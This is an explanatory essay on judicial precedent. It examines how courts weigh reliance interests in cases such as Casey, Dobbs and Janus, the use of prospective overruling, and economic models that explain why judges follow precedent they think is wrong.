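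Kozel answers that precedents are not promises, because the Court has openly reserved the right to change course. That weakens the comparison, but it still holds in part. Someone who says "you can normally count on me" promises less than someone who says "always," but still gives other people a reason to make plans. Varsava's argument shows that reliance should count for something, but not how much. Kozel's strongest complaint is that the Court has never explained why reliance deserves some protection and yet gives way to other considerations.

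Legislatures repeal laws that people have planned around, and few people think this violates anyone's rights. The law professor Michael Paulsen argues that court decisions deserve no more trust than statutes. Varsava thinks courts and legislatures have made different commitments. Legislators never promised to stand by their predecessors' choices, and they answer to voters. They are also better able than courts to find out who a change will hurt and to reduce the harm.

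Some replies to Kozel are more practical. People cannot always avoid relying on a precedent. The Supreme Court upheld paper money in the 19th century, and a citizen who doubts that ruling can hardly refuse to use banknotes. There is also no real market for insurance against changes in the law, and individuals may badly misjudge the risk. Kozel accepts all of this but thinks it justifies only limited protection. A company without insurance can still avoid relying too heavily on a favorable ruling. Even a poor forecaster can see that a recent decision by a closely divided court is less secure than a founding case that every justice reveres. These answers suit large companies with legal departments better than they suit ordinary people.

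Hedging can also be wasteful. If a mail-order company builds a smaller warehouse in case the tax rule changes, and the rule then lasts another 20 years, the company has given up useful business needlessly. But the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow points out that if the new rule will be better than the old one, society gets its benefits sooner when people adjust early. Whether a court should encourage reliance therefore depends partly on whether its overrulings tend to improve the law.

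Kozel proposes that courts ask what burden a change will place on society from now on, and treat past reliance mainly as evidence of that burden. Judges would no longer have to decide who deserved protection or whether a company should have seen the change coming. Under the older approach, they might even have to declare that the arrival of a particular new justice should have warned everyone that certain precedents would be overruled, which few judges would want to do.

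Kozel's focus on disruption makes the inquiry more manageable, but it gives a reckless investor the same weight as a careful one. It also makes a doubtful rule harder to overrule as an industry commits more to it, which is much how baseball's antitrust exemption lasted. Kozel acknowledges that his approach may give too little weight to fairness.

### How Casey and Dobbs treated reliance

The broadest view of reliance in American law comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which reaffirmed the central holding of *Roe v. Wade* (1973) that states could not ban abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. The controlling opinion, by three justices, conceded that the usual kind of reliance was missing. Reliance typically matters most in commerce, where people plan far ahead, whereas abortion is generally a response to an unplanned event, and couples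 could adjust to a ban almost at once.

The three justices nevertheless thought it unrealistic to consider only individual pregnancies. For two decades people had "organized intimate relationships and made choices" on the assumption that abortion would be available if contraception failed. Women's ability to take an equal part in economic and social life had come to depend partly on that assumption. The justices admitted that nobody could measure this reliance exactly, but they did not accept that as a reason to ignore it.

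The U.S. Supreme Court overruled both *Roe* and *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Justice Alito's majority opinion accepted *Casey*'s concession but rejected the rest of its argument about reliance. He wrote that the Court's cases protect "very concrete reliance interests," like those in property and contract. He considered the effect of abortion rights on women's lives an empirical question that is hard for anyone to answer, especially a court. The two sides had filed conflicting evidence, and he thought the Court had neither the authority nor the expertise to choose between them. He left the issue to legislatures, adding that women had made up 55.5% of Mississippi's voters in November 2020.

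Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, dissenting in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), answered that women of childbearing age had grown up expecting these protections, and they called the reliance "viscerally concrete," as Brian Roberts recounts. They also accused the majority of making radical change "too easy and too fast." Varsava argues that there was reliance even by the majority's own narrow standard. An abortion clinic's start-up spending on premises and equipment under the old rule looks like a clear example.

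Alito's argument about measurement is insufficient because a loss can be large even when it is hard to measure. By leaving out whatever it could not assess, the majority in effect valued it at zero. His argument about the proper role of judges is better. To decide how much weight women's reliance deserved, judges would have had to decide how far abortion rights had advanced women's equality, which was already part of the dispute over whether the Constitution protected those rights. Lash (2014) makes a similar point about *Casey* in *The cost of judicial error*, arguing that the three justices could extend the idea of reliance beyond property and contract only by drawing on a theory of equal protection. A judge who rejects that theory will probably see less reliance to protect, so reliance cannot serve as an independent check on the judge's view of the original decision.

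Brian Roberts concludes that the Court's analysis of reliance "often lacks clear and manageable standards," and that this lets justices reach the results they prefer. The Court treats reliance differently across his examples. It protected baseball's investments, but in *Citizens United* (2010) it gave almost no weight to the reliance of legislators who had written campaign-finance laws in line with its precedent. The *Slaughter* majority later gave similarly little weight to Congress's reliance. In other cases, the Court has discounted reliance because people could adapt quickly.

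He proposes that courts count only tangible reliance, meaning roughly that someone has spent or committed money because of the precedent. Changes in a person's beliefs or sense of security would not count. Judges could then ask for figures, as they do when someone claims damages for relying on a broken contract. He recognizes that causation would still be hard to prove. A woman who moved from Texas to Nevada before *Dobbs* may have done so for Nevada's abortion law, a better job, or both.

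Brian Roberts's criticism of the present standard is more convincing than his proposed replacement, a test based on spending. That test would be easier to apply, but it would favor people with money to spend. Roberts acknowledges that individuals will rarely have costs to match those of a large corporation. He also classes police officers' everyday use of a precedent as intangible reliance, even though retraining a police force is expensive and the Court in *Dickerson* treated that use as a good reason to keep *Miranda*.

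### Changing the rule only for the future

An overruling normally applies to past conduct as well as future conduct. Judges traditionally explained this by saying that they only declare the law, not make it, so a mistaken decision had never been the law. *The Effect of an Overruling Decision* (1940) quotes the 19th-century legal philosopher John Austin, who called this idea a "childish fiction." A court that wants to correct a rule without upsetting past plans can try prospective overruling, which drops the fiction. The court announces a new rule for future conduct and leaves earlier conduct under the old one.

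In the leading American case, *Gt. Northern Ry. v. Sunburst Co* (1932), Justice Cardozo recounts that the Sunburst Oil & Refining Company sued the Great Northern Railway to recover alleged freight overcharges. Montana's regulators had approved the railway's rates, but an earlier state court decision let shippers reclaim money if the regulators later found those rates too high. The Montana Supreme Court concluded that the earlier decision was wrong and said it would not follow it in future. But it still applied the old rule to this dispute, so the railway had to pay.

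The railway complained that this violated the federal Constitution. Cardozo, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that state courts may decide whether a new view of state law applies to earlier transactions. The decision protected shippers who had paid their bills expecting that they could reclaim any excess. The railway lost its money even though it had persuaded the state court that the old rule was wrong.

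Great Northern carried freight every day, so it could expect to benefit from the new rule later. Someone with a single claim, such as a person injured in an accident, would gain nothing from a change that applied only to future cases and would have little reason to pay a lawyer to argue for it. If courts always limited new rules to future cases, they would hear fewer challenges to bad rules, and most of those would come from organizations that expect to be in court again.

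A court can restore the incentive to challenge an old rule by applying the new rule to the successful challenger but not to anyone else whose claim arose under the old one. The U.S. Supreme Court did this in some criminal cases in the 1960s. But two people with identical claims then get different results because one reached the Court sooner.

In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Supreme Court largely gave up the practice of applying new rulings on federal law only to future events. In 1989 it had held that a state may not tax the pensions of retired federal employees while exempting those of its own retired employees. Retired federal employees in Virginia asked for refunds for earlier years, and the state's courts refused, reasoning that the 1989 ruling applied only to the future. The Supreme Court held instead that when it applies a rule of federal law to the parties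 before it, courts must also apply that rule in every case still open on direct review, even if the events happened before the ruling.

*Harper* keeps the incentive to sue and treats people with open cases alike. It burdens those who followed the old rule in good faith, in this case a state that had already collected the money and budgeted for it. The decision left in place the freedom that *Sunburst* gave state courts when they interpret their own state's law.

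In *National Westminster Bank v Spectrum Plus* (2005), Britain's House of Lords held that a 1979 High Court decision on bank loans was wrong. Spectrum, a small manufacturer, had borrowed from the bank, offered as security the money its customers owed it, and later gone into liquidation. Under the 1979 decision, the wording of the loan agreement would have put the bank ahead of certain other creditors, including the tax authorities. Banks had used similar wording for 25 years.

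The bank asked the law lords to change the rule only for future loans. Changing it for existing loans would cause the kind of harm they had promised in 1966 to bear in mind. Lord Nicholls accepted that an exceptional case might one day justify a ruling that applied only to the future, but the House refused to make one here. The 1979 decision came from a single trial judge and the House had never endorsed it, so the banks had taken a risk by relying on it. Because the House overruled the decision for existing agreements too, the other creditors moved ahead of the bank, and lenders had to bear the loss on those agreements.

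Even where courts allow it, prospective overruling protects only some plans. Suppose a court ends a tax exemption for city bonds but spares bonds that investors already hold. Those investors keep their tax-free interest, but a city that planned its next 20 years of building around cheap borrowing gets no relief, because it has not yet issued the bonds it meant to sell. Kozel points out more generally that a prospective ruling does nothing for people who invested on the assumption that the old rule would continue.

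### Leaving past judgments standing

A court can apply a new rule to every open case without reopening finished ones. The U.S. Supreme Court did something close to this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had objected to a regulation that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Court overruled *Chevron*, which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and told judges to work out the best reading themselves.

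Chief Justice Roberts denied that *Chevron* had produced any meaningful reliance, arguing that it left people unable to plan because agencies could repeatedly change their readings of statutes. But he added that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remained good law, and that a court could not overrule one merely because it had relied on *Chevron*. These positions are consistent if companies plan around specific regulations rather than the method judges use to review them. A manufacturer that has installed equipment to meet a pollution rule needs to know whether that rule is lawful, and a past judgment upholding it still settles that question.

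This protects agencies and companies that adapted to rules the courts had already upheld. It does not help an agency whose regulation no court has reviewed, even if officials wrote it expecting judges to defer to them. People who lost a case under *Chevron* have also gained little, because the old judgment stands unless they can show a further reason to overrule it. Justice Kagan doubted that this protection would hold, since a judge who wants to discard an old ruling can usually find another reason.

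The fishing companies benefited because the Court sent their cases back for judges to decide without deferring to the agency. The ruling also gave others good reason to challenge regulations, though much less reason if courts had already upheld them.

Finality matters more in criminal law because people may remain in prison under a rule that the court has rejected. The 2020 decision in *Ramos* required unanimous juries. Louisiana and Oregon had let 10 of 12 jurors convict, and Justice Gorsuch acknowledged that the two states might have to retry some cases, but he thought the defendants' constitutional rights mattered more. He also noted that separate limits on reopening old convictions already addressed the states' interest in finality.

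The Supreme Court decided *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021) on the basis of those limits. A Louisiana jury had convicted Thedrick Edwards of several serious crimes, some by 11 votes to 1 and others by 10 to 2, and he was serving life without parole. His ordinary appeals had ended long before *Ramos*. The Court held, 6 to 3, that prisoners in his position could not use *Ramos* to challenge their convictions in federal court.

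The states kept their old convictions, and victims and witnesses did not have to go through new trials many years after the events. The burden fell on prisoners whose appeals had ended, because federal courts will not apply a new rule of criminal procedure to their cases. That leaves them almost no reason to attack a bad precedent, though defendants whose appeals are still open have good reason to, since a win can reverse their convictions, as it did for Evangelisto Ramos. The Court left states free to apply new rules to old convictions. Oregon's highest court later applied *Ramos* to them, and Louisiana's refused.

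A limit of this kind may also make judges more willing to overrule, because correcting a rule causes less disruption when old cases stay closed. However, the people already harmed by the mistake in those cases get no remedy.

### Narrowing a precedent as a warning

Courts can also give notice of a change before they make it, much as a benchmark's maintainers may announce a retirement date. They usually do this by criticizing a precedent and refusing to extend it, while still applying it in the cases it directly covers. People who rely on the precedent can then start to prepare.

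The Court gave warning before *Janus*, the 2018 decision that ended bargaining fees for non-members of public-sector unions. In *Knox* (2012), the majority called the 1977 precedent that allowed those fees an anomaly. In *Harris v. Quinn* (2014), the Court listed the precedent's weaknesses and refused to extend it to home-care assistants in Illinois, but did not overrule it. When the Court overruled it in *Janus*, Justice Alito wrote that unions had been on notice for years, so any union that negotiated such a fee in that time must have known it might not last. He added that most of the contracts would expire within a few years anyway.

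Justice Kagan replied that more than 20 states had built their labor laws on the precedent, and that thousands of contracts covering millions of workers depended on it. She called the majority's use of its own recent criticisms "bootstrapping," because a court could justify overruling any precedent it disliked by first criticizing it in a few cases.

The two justices were in effect disagreeing about when reliance stops being reasonable. In *Quill*, Justice Scalia had written that people may always rely on a decision that the Court has not abandoned. On that view, people may keep relying on a decision after a warning, until the Court overrules it. Under Alito's approach, people have to read the Court's opinions for signs of doubt and allow for a possible overruling in their plans, as Kozel's argument would require. This makes warnings useful, but it also lets a majority weaken the reliance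 argument against overruling a precedent by expressing doubts about it. A warning deserves more weight if the court gives it in a case that required discussing the precedent, and if people then have enough time to act on it.

The warnings gave unions and state governments six years to adjust. Non-members meanwhile kept paying fees under a rule that several justices already thought unconstitutional. The warnings had a mixed effect on the incentive to sue. The home-care assistants in *Harris* won without an overruling, so people whom a weakened precedent only arguably covers have good reason to challenge it. Someone whom it clearly covers may pay for a lawsuit and get only another warning. Each warning also encourages the next challenger, because it shows that some justices are willing to go further.

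Even Mark Janus, who got the precedent overruled, could not recover the fees he had already paid. Janus, a child-support specialist employed by the state of Illinois, had been paying the union about $45 a month. He asked for the money back after he won, but a federal appeals court refused in 2019 because the union had collected the fees in good faith under a state law and a precedent that were valid at the time. He had won the right to stop paying, but for one employee that was worth far less than the cost of taking a case to the Supreme Court. An advocacy group that opposes compulsory union fees had supplied his lawyers.

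## Why a court would follow a decision it thinks wrong

People who have planned around a precedent want it to last, but that alone does not explain why a judge who thinks it wrong would follow it. Economists have suggested reasons that could persuade even a judge who cares only about good results. Following precedent might help people coordinate, give them time to adjust, stop later courts from undermining useful incentives, or let judges who disagree strike a bargain. Each argument depends on assumptions that hold in some areas of law but not others.

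### What counts as a wrong decision

If a court has a good enough reason to follow a precedent, following it is the right decision, all things considered. Kornhauser therefore uses "wrongly decided" in a narrower sense. A decision is wrong if, without the earlier case, the court should have decided the other way.

He imagines two judges, Henry and Liza, who hear cases about drivers injuring pedestrians. Henry adopts a negligence rule, under which a careful driver pays nothing. Liza later hears a similar case and prefers strict liability, under which even a careful driver pays for injuring a careful pedestrian.

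Liza might think Henry's rule is wrong because her values differ from his. The world may also have changed. If walking has become more valuable relative to driving, Henry's rule could be wrong now even if it was right at the time. Or Liza may know more than Henry did about how the two rules work. Kornhauser treats this third possibility as part of the other two and leaves aside how courts learn from the cases they decide.

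The remaining source of error he describes is the judges' fallibility. Suppose the ideal ruling depends on how much each driver and pedestrian gains from being on the road. Judges who try to measure this in every case may make so many mistakes that a cruder rule, based on averages, would do better overall. It would also save them time. But this supports following Henry's rule only if he chose it with the whole class of cases in mind. If he did what seemed best for the two people in front of him, Liza has no reason to expect his rule to work well on average.

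### Settling on one rule

In Kornhauser's first model, the judges have different values and nobody knows in advance which of them will hear a case. Two people must each choose left or right without consulting each other, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. Each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Neither minds which side it is, but each needs to know what the other will do, and they can predict this from a settled legal rule.

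Suppose one judge prefers a rule that people drive on the left, and another prefers the right. If each judge follows her own preference, drivers cannot tell which rule will apply, so they lose the benefit of having one. Both judges would rather have either rule than none, so each has a reason to follow whichever decision came first, even if she would have decided it differently.

This is a precise version of an old argument about predictability. *Why Stare Decisis?* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2013) traces the argument to 19th-century writers who thought that stable rules let lawyers give safe advice and let people trade with confidence. Contract law fits the argument fairly well. If the law is clear about who bears the risk of defective goods, the parties can agree on a lower price when it is the buyer and a higher one when it is the seller. They can also write a shorter contract than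 they would need if the rule were in doubt.

Most legal rules, however, favor one side. Kornhauser uses a second game to show the difference this makes. The players, Row and Column, again choose separately. Each also has a third option, which the table omits because they would not settle on it. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column chooses a | Column chooses c |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 5, 3 | 1, 2 |
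| Row chooses C | 4, 3 | 2, 5 |

The law could steer the players to the top left, which Row prefers, or to the bottom right, which Column prefers. At either outcome, neither player gains by changing its choice alone. But if the law is unclear and both guess at random, Row averages 3 and Column 3.25. Row does better this way than under a clear rule favoring Column, which gives Row only 2. Column does slightly better than under a clear rule favoring Row, which gives Column 3. A judge who sympathizes with one side may therefore prefer unsettled law to a settled rule that favors the other.

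Predictability has economic benefits, which give courts a strong reason to keep a precedent when almost any clear rule would work. That reason is weak if the precedent itself causes much of the harm.

### Giving people time to adjust

Kornhauser's other model has a single court whose values never change, the hardest setting for justifying stare decisis. The court wants to maximize the value people get from driving and walking, minus the costs of accidents, precautions and adapting to new rules.

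Neither rule gives everyone the right incentives. Under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for accidents, so they drive too much. Under strict liability, careful pedestrians can count on compensation, so they walk too much where cars might hit them. The court should choose the rule that restrains the less valuable activity.

Suppose driving is far more valuable at first, so negligence is the better rule, but walking gains value every year. Ignoring the cost of adapting, strict liability would be better from year 10. If the court switches then, pedestrians walk more at once because the new rule protects them. Drivers have a reason to drive less, but changing their habits is expensive. A delivery company might have to sell vans and redesign its routes, so it may prefer to pay for accidents until year 15.

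For those five years, people would be both driving and walking a great deal, and the resulting accidents could do more harm than keeping the old rule. The court may therefore do better to keep negligence until year 15, when the company will adapt immediately. Until then, it applies a rule that it would reject if nobody had to adapt. Kornhauser measures the strength of stare decisis by the length of this delay.

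The argument supports delaying an overruling, but not refusing one forever. It also depends on two groups responding to the change at different speeds. If only one group's behavior mattered, the court should change the rule as soon as it became outdated. In a related model by Blume and Rubinfeld, people decide only how careful to be, and the court does best by repeatedly moving its standard part of the way toward the new ideal.

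Kornhauser also finds a case in which predictability does harm. When drivers and pedestrians do not know who will have to pay for an accident, both have some reason to travel less. If the ideal is a moderate amount of driving and walking, this uncertainty can produce better results than any fixed rule. He concludes that stare decisis is surprisingly difficult to justify once one spells out the practice and the kind of court, though he does not reject it. He counts four kinds of justification and four kinds of court, and his two models cover at most two of the 16 combinations.

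### Committing later courts to a tough rule

Courts usually hear a dispute after the people involved have made their important decisions. When a company sues a rival for copying its patented drug, it has already paid for the research, so a ruling for the rival would increase competition and lower the price without undoing that research. But companies that expect such rulings will invest less in the next drug. Similarly, a court can avoid a wasteful liquidation by letting a struggling firm renegotiate its debts, but lenders who expect this will be less willing to lend.

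Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem, because the best rule to announce in advance differs from the best ruling to make afterwards. Anderlini and colleagues argue that stare decisis reduces the problem. They assume that all courts have the same values and want what is best for society. In their model, one court hears one case in each period. If existing precedents cover the case, the court must make the tough ruling. If they don't, it can choose a tough or a lenient ruling. Choosing the tough ruling extends the precedents to more cases, while choosing the lenient one leaves them unchanged.

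A tough ruling gives a worse result in the current case, but under stare decisis it also makes later courts more likely to be tough. A court that cares about the future may accept the worse result now for that reason. Without stare decisis, a ruling could not influence later courts, so every court would be lenient.

In their numerical example, a tough ruling is worth 15 and a lenient one 5 when judged in advance. Once the dispute has reached court, the tough ruling is still worth 15 but the lenient one is worth 20. Leniency therefore gains 5 today, while each future case that precedent makes tough gains 10. The court gives each period four-fifths of the weight of the one before, so all future periods together count four times as much as the present. A tough ruling is worth making on its own account only if

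5 < 4 × 10 × (increase in the share of cases that precedents cover).

The increase must therefore be more than 12.5 percentage points. In the example, each new tough ruling adds less than the last.

| Share of cases covered now | Share after another tough ruling | Future gain from that ruling | Gain from leniency today | Chance that a court free to choose is tough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 56% | 9.8 | 5 | 18% |
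| 56% | 75% | 7.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 75% | 87% | 4.6 | 5 | 0% |

The law stops developing when precedents cover three-quarters of cases. Courts remain lenient in the other quarter, because too few open cases are left for another tough ruling to do much good. The average case, judged in advance, is then worth 12.5, compared with 5 without stare decisis and 15 if courts were always tough.

The values in the last column of the table are low because each court would rather leave the tough ruling to a successor. If a court knew that the next one free to choose would be tough, it could be lenient today and still get most of the future benefit. But if every court reasoned this way, none would be tough. In the only stable outcome, courts that are free to choose pick between tough and lenient rulings at random, with the probabilities in the table. At those rates, precedents take about 32 cases on average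 to reach three-quarters coverage.

Random rulings make courts less predictable, which is awkward for a theory of precedent, and Anderlini and colleagues point out the contrast with the usual justification for precedent. A bigger difficulty is that they assume precedents bind, so no court in the model can overrule one. Yet the gain that makes leniency attractive in an open case would also give a court a reason to overrule a tough precedent. The model therefore explains why a society would want its courts to practice stare decisis, but not why a supreme court that can overrule precedents would follow them.

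The model also assumes, mostly for simplicity, that lenient rulings set no precedent. If they did, stare decisis could entrench leniency too. The tough rule in the model is by definition the right one to announce in advance, and a court regrets it only because it is looking at the dispute afterwards. But critics of *Brulotte*, the 1964 ban on royalties after a patent expires, think it was a bad rule even when it was announced, because it prevents useful agreements. The need for commitment gives a court no reason to keep a rule that was bad from the beginning.

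Legislation can also commit courts in advance. In *Statute Law or Case Law?*, Anderlini, Felli and Riboni conclude that statutes work better than precedent where cases are similar and conditions change little, but worse where flexibility matters more. In *Legal efficiency and consistency* (2020), they find that courts are more consistent under common law than under civil law, which relies mainly on statutes, but they cannot say in general which system leaves people better off.

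Niblett, Posner and Shleifer studied how one such rule, the economic loss rule, developed in practice. This American doctrine stops people from suing for negligence and similar wrongs when they have lost only money. It encourages them to deal with such risks in their contracts, but a judge may sympathize with a buyer whose warranty has just run out. For about 20 years from 1970, courts in at least some states moved toward the rule. In the early 1990s, appeals courts began to allow more and more exceptions.

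Anderlini and colleagues consider the later trend consistent with their model, because courts that are free to choose become more lenient over time. But in their own example, the overall share of lenient rulings falls from 56% to 40% and then to 25%, because precedents leave fewer courts free to choose. The 2011 version of *Why Stare Decisis?* acknowledges the mismatch, since the model predicts that exceptions settle down rather than fall and then rise. The evidence supports their prediction that the law stops short of the best rule, but not their account of how the law reaches that point.

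### A bargain between judges who disagree

Judges with different values may follow precedent because each benefits when the others follow it too. *Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls* (Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran, 2019) compares this practice to log-rolling, in which politicians trade votes. In the paper's model, a randomly chosen judge decides each case, but all the judges care about the result. The key assumption is that judges mind a wrong ruling more when the right answer seems clearer to them.

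Their two-judge example can be put into miles per hour. Judge Lane thinks a driver who causes an accident should be liable if the car was going faster than 40 mph. Judge Reed would set the threshold at 60. Half the cases involve a driver going 45 mph and half a driver going 55, and each judge is equally likely to hear either kind. Lane would hold both drivers liable, and Reed would hold neither. When a case goes against a judge's view, that judge's loss is the gap between the driver's speed and the judge's threshold.

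The judges could each decide as they think best, or they could both apply a compromise threshold of 50 mph.

| Speed and judge | Ruling if each judge decides alone | Lane's loss | Reed's loss | Ruling under the compromise | Lane's loss | Reed's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph, Lane | liable | 0 | 15 | not liable | 5 | 0 |
| 45 mph, Reed | not liable | 5 | 0 | not liable | 5 | 0 |
| 55 mph, Lane | liable | 0 | 5 | liable | 0 | 5 |
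| 55 mph, Reed | not liable | 15 | 0 | liable | 0 | 5 |
| Average | | 5 | 5 | | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The compromise halves the average loss for both judges. Each still disagrees with the result in half the cases, but only in the half that matters less to that judge. Lane gives way on the driver at 45 mph, who was barely over Lane's threshold, and in return Reed gives way on the driver at 55.

Each judge still has a reason to cheat. When Lane hears the case of the driver at 45 mph, applying the compromise costs Lane 5. If Lane breaks the agreement, Reed will stop cooperating, and every later case will cost Lane an average of 5 instead of 2.5. Let δ be the weight that Lane gives each case relative to the one before it. Lane will keep the agreement if

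5 ≤ 2.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2.5 × δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 2/3. The same condition applies to Reed. A judge may meet it by being patient, or because similar cases come up often, so that the other judge can retaliate soon. Cameron and colleagues therefore expect judges to follow common rules more consistently in areas of law with many lawsuits.

The condition is stricter when a case can involve any speed. Lane would lose nearly 10 by excusing a driver at just under 50 mph, so the temptation to break the agreement is stronger. The formula requires a δ of about 0.84 if three-quarters of all cases fall between the two judges' thresholds, and about 0.92 if only a third do. The agreement is therefore easier to sustain when the judges disagree over more cases, because both lose more if it collapses.

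The compromise must also be reasonably fair. With speeds spread evenly and each judge equally likely to sit, even very patient judges would accept a common threshold only between about 46 and 54 mph. Outside that range, one of them would do better without an agreement. A judge who decides most of the cases can demand a threshold closer to their own. This could be one reason a precedent loses support after new appointments, even if nobody has changed their mind about it.

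Judges who cannot sustain a full compromise may still manage a partial one. Lane might agree to excuse everyone below 44 mph and Reed to hold everyone above 56 liable, while each decides alone in cases between those speeds. These first concessions matter little to the judge making them but a lot to the other judge. Cameron and colleagues think American law on police searches may work this way. Judges largely agree about the most intrusive searches of homes and about drugs in plain view in a car, but decisions in the cases between seem to follow no consistent rule.

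This argument fails if judges mind every wrong ruling equally. Lane and Reed would each be unhappy with half the results with or without the compromise, so neither would gain from it. Some judges may well think this way, since a litigant with a slightly stronger claim than the law requires is as entitled to win as one with an overwhelming claim.

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, doubt that real judges could maintain such bargains. They would have to settle on one of many possible agreements and respond correctly to everything their colleagues had done before. An existing precedent might help by giving judges an obvious place to draw the line. Cameron and colleagues do not try to explain in detail which agreement judges would choose.

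Their model also fits an appeals court that assigns each case to a few of its judges better than it fits the U.S. Supreme Court, where all the justices normally hear each case together. They suggest that something similar could happen there because the justice who writes an opinion has considerable influence over the rule, but they have not modeled it. A bargain that suits the judges also may not serve the public. If 40 mph is the right threshold, a compromise at 50 consistently lets some dangerous drivers escape liability. The compromise does benefit the public by giving two people who drove at the same speed the same result.

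### What happens when judges overrule freely

Gennaioli and Shleifer modeled courts without such a bargain, using cases about dog bites. Some judges favor dog owners, some favor victims and some are unbiased. Each replaces the existing rule if it is far enough from the judge's own preference to justify the effort. The first rule lasts if the judges' views are close together, but if they are far apart, the law swings back and forth as different judges hear cases. Stability does not make the law better on average in this model, because a ban on overruling leaves the public stuck with the first judge's bias, and the expected harm is exactly the same as when judges overrule freely. The advantage of stability must then come from predictability and equal treatment, which the model's measure of harm leaves out. Overruling can even lead to the best rule if unbiased judges can overrule more easily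 than biased ones and the biased judges are not too extreme.

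## How binding precedent affects learning and lasting error

Law can be bad even when no judge is biased. Judges who all want the same result may not know which rule will produce it, and finding out takes time and money. A court that follows an earlier ruling saves that time and money, but it may apply the ruling where it does not fit, or repeat a mistake.

### Investigating a case or copying a precedent

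In *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, Baker and Mezzetti (2010) model a court that has to learn which conduct to permit. They place every case on a scale from 0 to 1. The court should permit conduct below some point and penalize conduct above it, but it does not know where that point is.

In one of their examples, trespassers hurt themselves in a sand pit. Suppose the court has studied two such cases. It excused an owner with a tall fence and warning signs when drunken teenagers got hurt (0.2 on the scale), and held an owner with a poor fence liable when preschool children got hurt (0.8). The right line must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and the court has no reason to think any point in that range is more likely than another.

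When a new case arrives, the court can investigate it fully, at a cost C, and learn the right answer for that case. Or it can copy the nearer precedent and risk an error that causes society a loss of L. At 0.25, close to the teenagers' case, copying gives the wrong result only 8% of the time. At 0.5, it is wrong half the time. If C is a quarter of L, a court that thinks only about the present case will investigate between 0.35 and 0.65 and copy everywhere else. Even when C is very small, the court will copy if a case is close enough to a precedent, because the risk of error is almost zero. So judges in this model follow precedent to save work, although nothing obliges them to.

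A court that also cares about later cases has more reason to investigate, because each answer narrows the range of doubt. Let G be the width of that range, and δ the weight the court gives each period relative to the one before. Investigating a case in the middle of the range avoids an average loss of L/2 now and halves the range for the future. That is worthwhile only if

C < L/2 + δLG / (8(1 − δ)).

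The last term is the value of making fewer mistakes later. It shrinks as G shrinks, because fewer future cases fall within a narrower range. Suppose an error costs 10 and δ is 0.9. If an investigation costs 8, the court stops learning once the range is down to about 0.27. It then fixes its line in the middle of that range and, on average, decides up to 7% of all later cases wrongly. If an investigation costs 6, the court stops at about 0.09 and on average decides up to 2% wrongly. If an investigation costs 5 or less, the court never stops learning, and its line converges on the right one.

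When investigations are expensive, the law settles into a mixture of good and bad rules, even though every judge wants good ones. The court knows its line is probably slightly wrong, but finding out by how much would cost more than the errors do. Baker and Mezzetti's example is the "mailbox rule" in contract law, under which an acceptance takes effect when someone posts it. Courts have made few exceptions to it, perhaps because people who dislike the rule can write a different one into their contracts.

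The model also implies that a sensible court will sometimes treat identical cases differently. Suppose the court in the sand-pit example investigates only cases between 0.4 and 0.6. A case about ten-year-olds who climb a fairly good fence is at 0.62, so the court follows the preschool case and makes the owner pay. The court then investigates a case about eleven-year-olds at 0.58 and finds that the owner should not pay. The right line must now lie between 0.58 and 0.8, which puts 0.62 much closer to the permitted end, so the next owner in that position wins. In the version published in 2012, Baker and Mezzetti add that such inconsistencies become less likely as the court learns.

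In this model the court never has to overrule a decision it based on an investigation, because investigations always find the right answer. Errors arise only when the court stretches a sound precedent too far. Baker and Mezzetti argue that occasional mistakes in investigations would cancel out over time. But this would require the court to investigate similar questions repeatedly, which a court that relies on precedent tends not to do.

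Cameron and Kornhauser reach a more hopeful result in *Learning the Law Together*. In their model, case-by-case learning converges on the best rule, and does so faster if people adapt to the settled parts of the law, because more of the remaining disputes then bring new information. In Baker and Mezzetti's model, by contrast, cases arrive at random regardless of the law.

### Why binding rulings make early judges more careful

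*Learning While Setting Precedents* (Chen and Eraslan, 2020) uses a similar model, but every ruling sets a precedent, including rulings made without investigation. It compares a court free to depart from its precedents with one that must follow them even after learning that they are wrong. In the main model, an investigation reveals exactly where the line should be.

One of their examples is the non-compete clause, which stops employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. The figures here are invented to illustrate the simplest version of the model. Half the disputes involve one-year clauses and half involve three-year clauses. The longest clause worth allowing is six months, two years or four years, each equally likely. A court that does not investigate will allow one-year clauses and ban three-year ones, and each ruling has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The loss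 to society is 3 for wrongly allowing a one-year clause and 6 for wrongly banning a three-year clause. Each period again counts for 0.9 of the one before.

| Cost of an investigation | A free court investigates | A bound court, in its first case, investigates | Expected loss from wrong rulings, free court | Expected loss from wrong rulings, bound court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | either clause | either clause | 0 | 0 |
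| 12 | three-year clauses only | either clause | 0.9 | 0 |
| 15 | three-year clauses only | three-year clauses only | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| 16 | neither | neither | 15 | 15 |

When an investigation costs 12, a free court allows a one-year clause without investigating. It can wait for a three-year clause, investigate then, and correct its treatment of both. A bound court would have to keep allowing one-year clauses even if they proved harmful, so it investigates at the start. Chen and Eraslan quote George Washington, who wrote in 1790 that he worried almost anything he did might become a precedent.

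At a cost of 15, the same rigidity is harmful. If a one-year clause comes first, the bound court allows it without investigating. When a three-year clause arrives later, the court bans it, again without investigating, because the findings could no longer change how it treats one-year clauses. One of the two rulings has a two-in-three chance of being wrong, and nobody can correct it. Chen and Eraslan find that a bound court investigates more than a free one at first but, as in this example, less later, as precedents accumulate.

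Binding precedent therefore works better when investigations cost little relative to the harm errors do. If every error in the example did a fifth more harm, an investigation costing 15 would fall in the range where the bound court does better. When cases can fall anywhere on a scale, even a bound court decides some early ones without investigating, so some errors become permanent. Chen and Eraslan give a numerical example in which society is still better off with binding precedent, because the extra care at the start prevents more harm than the lasting errors cause.

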